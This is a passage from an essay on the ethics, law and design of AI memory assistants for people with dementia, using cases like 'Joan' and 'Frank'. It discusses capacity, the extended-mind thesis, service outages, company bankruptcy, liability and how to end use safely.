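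Waiting a day wouldn't harm the charity and might save Frank's money, which could be impossible to recover. The assistant should ask him to wait until tomorrow, tell him that the caller's number isn't on his checked list, and offer to ring the bank on the number that is. If he still wants to pay the caller, the assistant should contact the friend he chose for money matters, not Claire or Daniel, who both expect to inherit. It shouldn't pretend that the payment has failed.

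If Frank explains the next morning that a lifeboat crew once saved his brother and that he can afford the gift, the assistant should help him send it. He is entitled to make the gift even if Claire thinks he is being foolish.

### Who sets the limits, and whether software should judge capacity

Setting these responses by diagnosis, with one set of safeguards for mild dementia and another for severe, would be cheap, predictable and easy to explain to a regulator, but it would repeat the mistake that annoyed the people with mild impairment in Meng and colleagues' study. The Mental Capacity Act also forbids anyone to conclude that a person lacks capacity merely because of a condition. An enduring power of attorney can have a similar effect to a diagnosis. Alzheimers NZ's *Risk, rights, and supported decision-making in dementia support* warns that in New Zealand, other people usually take over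 the decisions once one comes into force. Activating one shouldn't switch every safeguard to its strictest setting.

Separate settings for each decision fit the law better, because Joan may be able to decide about a walk but not about a loan. They also take more work, and someone still has to judge how she is doing that day.

Settings based on her own earlier choices give her the most say. She can choose who the assistant rings, how long it waits and which risks she is willing to take. But she can't foresee everything, and her choices go out of date. If she comes to hate strict settings she chose in January, her objection should normally outweigh them, as it did with the kitchen microphone, unless the danger is serious and she no longer understands it.

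One reasonable arrangement has separate settings for walks, medicine and money, based on Joan's own choices. Her supporter can review them with her every few months and after any real emergency. The company should add only a few fixed rules, for immediate danger to life. The assistant also has to respect changes to Joan's choices. In Medda and Gong's design, if she withdraws permission to contact Ruth, the system blocks the call and uses another approved route, which may be a professional service for people with no family. Because sending a message doesn't mean that anyone is coming, the system keeps the task open until somebody accepts it.

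Meng and colleagues want systems to adjust themselves, for instance by relaxing oversight when someone shows good judgement on small decisions, or by simplifying a task when slow replies suggest fatigue. Simplifying a task is fairly harmless, but a slow reply may only mean that Joan was looking for her glasses, and taking away a choice because of it would amount to a capacity assessment that she doesn't know about.

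If Joan lacked capacity for one in 50 of her everyday decisions, software that judged capacity with 95% sensitivity and specificity would be wrong about 72% of the time when it flagged her as unable to decide. Software also can't hold the reasonable belief that the law requires, or defend it to a court. There is still a serious argument for letting it judge capacity, because somebody has to make a judgement at three in the morning, doctors often disagree with each other, and software would at least be consistent. But consistency wouldn't prevent the false alarms that result when incapacity is rare. Medda and Gong's system leaves the judgement to people and only checks what they have recorded.

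If Joan seems confused, an assistant can still take that as a reason to ask her a question or fetch someone, but not as a reason to ignore her answer. Most steps on the ladder, including the top one, don't require a finding about capacity. If Joan has fallen and isn't responding, the assistant can call an ambulance without knowing what she is able to decide. If she turns out to be fine, she can send the crew away.

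## Keeping the assistant working, and ending its use

Joan may gradually arrange her days around an assistant that reminds her to take her pills and can ring Margaret when Joan is lost. One day Joan, her family or the company will end its use. Some philosophers think that taking such a device from someone who depends on it can be more like injuring her than taking her property.

### Otto's notebook

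The idea comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, available for her to act on. Otto's notebook plays the same role for him, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked up the address, and that his mind extends into the notebook. Anyone who disagrees has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, and replying only that Inga's information is inside her head begs the question.

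Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to the wrong street. On their view, the two men have different beliefs.

Four features make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access the information, he automatically trusts it, and it is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

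Joan's assistant meets the first condition for her pills, because it reminds her every morning, but not for the boiler, because the kitchen microphone is off and she has to ask someone else.

Access is easy while the service works, and Clark and Chalmers allow for interruptions. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, and Inga can't use her memory while she is asleep. Clark and Chalmers would be more reluctant to credit a belief to someone who had to struggle for the information and got mixed results. A user would be in that position if the assistant's search often missed the right passage.

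It is harder to show that Joan trusts the assistant automatically. She probably believes most of what it tells her, but her page says to ring the surgery before changing any tablets. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people shouldn't automatically accept what a language model tells them, so a well-used model is something they consult rather than part of their minds. If so, teaching Joan to check the assistant makes it safer but also less a part of her mind. Automatic trust may not be essential, though. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* imagines Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to him when he sees a face, but since they are always right, it would be odd to deny that he remembers them.

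The assistant meets the past endorsement criterion least well. Otto wrote his own entries, while Joan has never seen most of hers. A summary that she played and approved before leaving the surgery would count as endorsed, but the assistant's guess about Ruth's Thursdays wouldn't.

### Objections to the extended mind

Someone could steal Otto's notebook, which makes it seem less secure than a memory, but Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory could also fail if a surgeon tampered with her brain or she drank too much. Otto also has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga simply remembers. Clark and Chalmers answer that looking at the notebook counts as perceiving something outside his mind only if one has already decided that the notebook is outside it. A notebook also works nothing like a brain, but *Hallucinating with AI* recounts the philosopher John Sutton's view that memory tools don't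 need to resemble a brain to support remembering.

The embedded view, a more serious rival, accepts that Otto depends on his notebook but holds that it only helps a mind that is entirely in his head. Clark and Chalmers think this adds a needless step to every explanation of what he does. Even if that is a fair complaint about explanations, it is a weak basis for deciding what anyone owes Joan.

### Whether interfering with it is like injuring her

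Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter as much, morally, as interfering with the person. Building on this, the philosophers Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos offer an argument about assault that they think is worth serious consideration. Deliberately harming the part of a person responsible for her mental faculties is an assault on her, so if a device can be such a part, deliberately damaging it can be an assault too. For a device to count, they require that it and its user keep affecting each other, as when someone works through a long sum on paper. An assistant that Joan asks two questions a day might not meet that requirement.

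Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, consider what this would mean for companies. They imagine an app for people with Alzheimer's disease whose first users come to rely on it during testing. The company then redesigns the app to run on more devices, which could help millions of people, but it can no longer afford to maintain the first version. Adding up the benefits favours the redesign, but a strict right against interference with one's mind would forbid it. Clowes and colleagues leave the dilemma open.

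Chatterjee proposes in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* that the law treat unlawful interference with such objects as akin to battery. Ruiz Rivera (2026) replies in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* that the extended mind adds nothing here, because it is a mistake to assume that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage.

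Ruiz Rivera's view seems the better guide for Joan. A wheelchair and a garden chair are both property, but smashing the wheelchair is far worse because of what its owner can no longer do. Treating the assistant as part of Joan could also work against her. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruiter whose AI system turns out to be biased. If the system is a tool, the blame seems to fall on its developer, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions look like her own. By that reasoning, a misheard dose would be Joan's mistake, and the company could avoid blame. Ruth could also argue that Joan mustn't switch the assistant off because it is part of her mind.

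### The record and Joan's life story

Richard Heersmink argues that who we are depends partly on the story we tell about our lives. People build that story from their memories, and photographs, diaries and souvenirs can supply details they have forgotten. He thinks looking after these objects helps preserve the identity of someone with dementia, and suggests life story books, memory boxes and wearable cameras.

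On this view, Joan could lose more than answers about tablets if her record disappeared. But a life story selects events and connects them, which a record of two years of medical appointments doesn't do. An hour of Joan talking about her wedding photographs would probably be worth more to her than that record.

In *The Person as Environmentally Integrated*, Matilda Carter (2024) objects to describing dementia as the destruction of a person. She cites a study of British adults with early-stage dementia, most of whom reported little change in their overall identity. She argues that being a person depends on an environment that people share, and that dementia doesn't take this away. So nobody should sell Joan a subscription by telling her she needs it to remain herself.

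The record can also lead the assistant to act on Joan's old preferences. Clowes and colleagues imagine an assistant that keeps offering takeaway food to a man who has just started a diet. If Joan no longer wants to go to church, the assistant should stop suggesting it, however often she used to go.

### Outages, updates and the monthly bill

A company that invites people with failing memories to rely on its product owes them more than an ordinary app maker owes its users, whichever theory of mind is right.

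A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If the failures come at random, Joan will miss about two of her 365 morning reminders, and if all 44 hours come at once, she could miss two in a row. Reminders should therefore run on the phone, without needing the internet. When the assistant can't reach the record, it should tell her so, because "I have no memory of that" suggests that nothing was recorded. A long failure should also trigger a message to her supporter, since Joan may not notice a reminder that never sounds.

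Updates are a harder case. Clowes and colleagues quote two other researchers who want informed consent before any update or discontinuation, but point out that an app may stop working if its user refuses an update, and that a company also puts the user at risk if it leaves a security hole open.

A reasonable compromise is to treat repairs differently from changes. The company should fix security holes and wrong answers promptly and tell Joan's supporter what it did. It should let Joan refuse changes to what the assistant does or how she uses it, and keep the old version running for some months. A new language model counts as a change even if the interface stays the same, because it may guess more often. Clowes and colleagues imagine an ordinary user taking weeks to get used to a complex app, and Joan may never get used to a new one.

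The price matters for the same reason. According to the Alzheimer's Society's *'A friend in the house'*, the CrossSense glasses will cost £1,000, plus £50 a month for the app. That comes to £1,600 in the first year and £4,000 over five years, if the price doesn't rise and the glasses don't break. The glasses also need Wi-Fi and are currently designed for the home, so Joan would need something else for her walks.

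A customer who depends on a service can't easily leave when the price goes up. Before she starts, Joan should know how long the price will stay the same and which functions would keep working if she stopped paying. The company should also expect people with dementia to miss payments. If Joan's bank card expires, the company should ring her and her supporter before it stops anything, and keep the pill reminders running in the meantime.

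### When the company fails

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company wanted to sell its platform along with its users' conversations. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. The judge didn't require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one.

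The first bid for Character.AI's chat data came from a one-day-old firm. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed $10 million agreement covered more than 21 million American accounts and didn't limit how the buyer could use or pass on the data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) says the promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale.

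The same firm won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It says it is transferring the information so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that it will not transfer the accounts of under-18s. The court must still approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

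Both sides have a point in Joan's case. She agreed to let one company keep what her doctor told her, and she may no longer be able to consent to another company keeping it. But if the court ordered the company to delete everything, she would lose the record she relies on. Her contract should require the company to give her a copy before any sale and require any buyer to keep the original promises. It should also keep the record sealed until Joan, or whoever may lawfully decide for her, agrees to the move. The reminders can continue meanwhile, since they need very little of her data.

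People with brain implants have already lost devices they wanted to keep. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures. In 2013, after three years with it, she learned that its maker, NeuroVista, had run out of money and that the implant would have to be removed. She consented to the operation but hadn't wanted to lose the device. According to the Star-Telegram, she had felt like a new person with it, and that person was gone once it was removed. *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, a study of her case, examines whether so close a union of person and machine raises human rights issues. The researchers argued that only medical necessity should justify removing an implant that may have become part of someone's self.

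Their rule might not have let Leggett keep the implant. Without a company to replace a failing battery or deal with a broken lead, keeping it could have become dangerous. The company's collapse helped create the medical reason for removal, so only money set aside earlier to maintain the device would have helped.

Uni Nova, the University of Basel's magazine, reports that over 700 other patients kept their headache implants but could no longer use the software that controlled them after Autonomic Technologies ran out of money in late 2019. *The ethics of explantation* describes Joseph Fins's principle of non-abandonment, under which those who run and sponsor an implant trial must continue to provide and pay for care. Developers disagree about this. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one called it a grey area because participants consent after hearing many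 times that they may not benefit.

That defence is much weaker for Joan, who may have forgotten every warning by the time the service closes. But removing her assistant takes no surgery, and another company could replace it. A smaller duty therefore seems fair: enough money in reserve to run the service for six months after the company fails, and help moving to something else.

### Whether relying on it weakens memory

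Joan might also worry that she will remember less if the assistant remembers for her. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists atrophy of the ability that AI extends as a distinctive risk, and *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a similar fear about people who let AI advisers do their moral and practical reasoning. Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) cites studies in which students who had more trust in an AI agent's answers put less effort into checking sources. That finding concerns how students check sources, not how patients remember. Trust may not be the cause, since careful students may both trust less and check more.

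Rehabilitation research provides more relevant evidence. In the main NeuroPage trial, neither the people with traumatic brain injuries nor the stroke survivors were worse, on average, after returning their pagers than at the start. This suggests that the prompts did not erode what people could do for themselves. But participants had the pagers for only about seven weeks, and the pagers did not answer questions. The effect of using a memory assistant for years is unknown.

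The risk probably depends on which ability the assistant takes over. Joan loses little by letting the assistant remember appointments that her own memory never stored. But she can still find her way round the park and choose what to cook, and she might lose confidence in both if the assistant always did them for her. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a taxonomy that separates using AI to support memory from letting it decide what to think. It is fine for Joan to ask the assistant which day the bins go out, but if she starts asking it whether she likes choir, somebody should encourage her to go and find out.

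The man who was in a car crash has more to lose, because some of his abilities may be coming back. His assistant could ask him what comes next in the recipe and tell him only if he is stuck. His therapist could make the assistant wait longer before telling him as he improves.

Joan can also come to depend on the assistant without any change in her brain. Once it works, Ruth stops ringing at eight, the wall calendar comes down and Margaret no longer mentions the dentist. If the service then fails, Joan is worse off than before she got it. Keeping some of the old arrangements going is the easiest protection.

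### Who answers for harm

If a misheard dose puts Joan in hospital, the law that applies will depend on where she lives and how the company described its product.

| Rule | What it could do for someone like Joan | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Requires evidence of safety and performance before sale | Since May 2021 |
| British rules on monitoring medical devices | Require makers to track problems and report serious incidents | Since 16 June 2025 |
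| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerability | Forbids harmful manipulation of people because of age or disability | Since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for higher-risk medical devices | Add requirements such as logging and human oversight | August 2027 in the original Act; in 2025 the Commission proposed allowing until August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Lets injured people claim for defective software | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
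| UK rules on unfair commercial practices | Let the regulator fine firms that mislead or pressure consumers | Since 6 April 2025 |

The European definition of a medical device includes software intended to compensate for an injury or disability, which seems to describe a memory assistant. But whether a product qualifies depends on the purpose its maker gives it, and general-purpose and lifestyle software is excluded. A company might call its assistant a lifestyle product to avoid the cost of approval. Advertising counts as evidence of the purpose, so that label will be hard to defend if the company's advertisements show people with dementia taking their pills.

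The AI Act's ban applies only if the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort the person's behaviour, by design or in effect, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An assistant that frightened Joan out of cancelling might fall under the ban if she kept paying money she couldn't afford, but an accidental transcription error wouldn't.

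She would need product liability law for that error. The new EU directive expressly covers software, and a maker can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by failing to supply a necessary safety update. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive won't help Joan in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 predates apps and it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product. The Law Commission is reviewing that law. Meanwhile, she could rely on negligence, or on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described.

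Any of these claims would need evidence of what the assistant told her. The company should keep the answer, the audio it was based on and the version of the software, because Joan won't remember the conversation.

### Ending use

Wanting to stop using the assistant is reason enough for Joan to stop. Somebody should also consider ending its use if it upsets her, if she no longer acts on its reminders, if a move into residential care makes it redundant, or if the company announces that it is closing. Worsening dementia isn't a sufficient reason by itself, since she may still like being told what day it is.

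If she objects to being recorded, the recording should stop at once. The reminders and answers can usually go more slowly:

1. Put the paper fallback in place first. One page by the phone should give her medicines, the pharmacist's number, the people she can ring and who visits on which days. A pillbox and a wall calendar cover most of the rest. Ideally she has had all of this since the day she started, and somebody updates it every week.
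2. Withdraw one function at a time. Ruth could ring at eight for a fortnight while the assistant's reminder stays off, and count the pills left in the box.
3. If Joan misses more pills than before, bring the reminder back or find a person or a simpler device to replace it. If she manages, move on to the next function.
4. Export what she wants to keep, as ordinary text, sound and picture files that open without the company's software. Her supporter should open a few before anyone closes the account.
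5. Cancel the payments, delete what remains and get the company's written confirmation.
6. Visit after a month. Joan may still be asking a dead device about her tablets.

This order is based on common sense, not a trial. The second step is there because nobody can be sure in advance whether Joan will keep her routines without the prompts.

The export may be incomplete. Data protection law in Britain and the EU lets Joan ask for a copy of her personal data, but the right to receive it in a reusable format covers only the data she provided, not conclusions the software drew about her. The company should promise the whole record in its contract. Her copy also contains other people's words, so whoever prepares it should remove anything Margaret said in confidence before it goes to Ruth.

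Joan should decide early what happens to the record after her death. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though EU countries can make their own rules, and British data protection law covers only living people. Margaret's privacy would still be protected after Joan died, but Joan's would depend largely on the contract, duties of confidence and her relatives' good sense. She could choose to have everything deleted, or leave a few recordings to named people. Her consent to being recorded as a memory aid doesn't extend to letting anyone build a talking imitation of her.

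If she leaves no instructions, the company should lock the record when she dies and delete it after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because deleting it immediately could destroy evidence. For example, if Frank dies before anyone settles whether his £3,000 was a loan, his executor may need the April conversation with Daniel, but not Frank's other recorded conversations.
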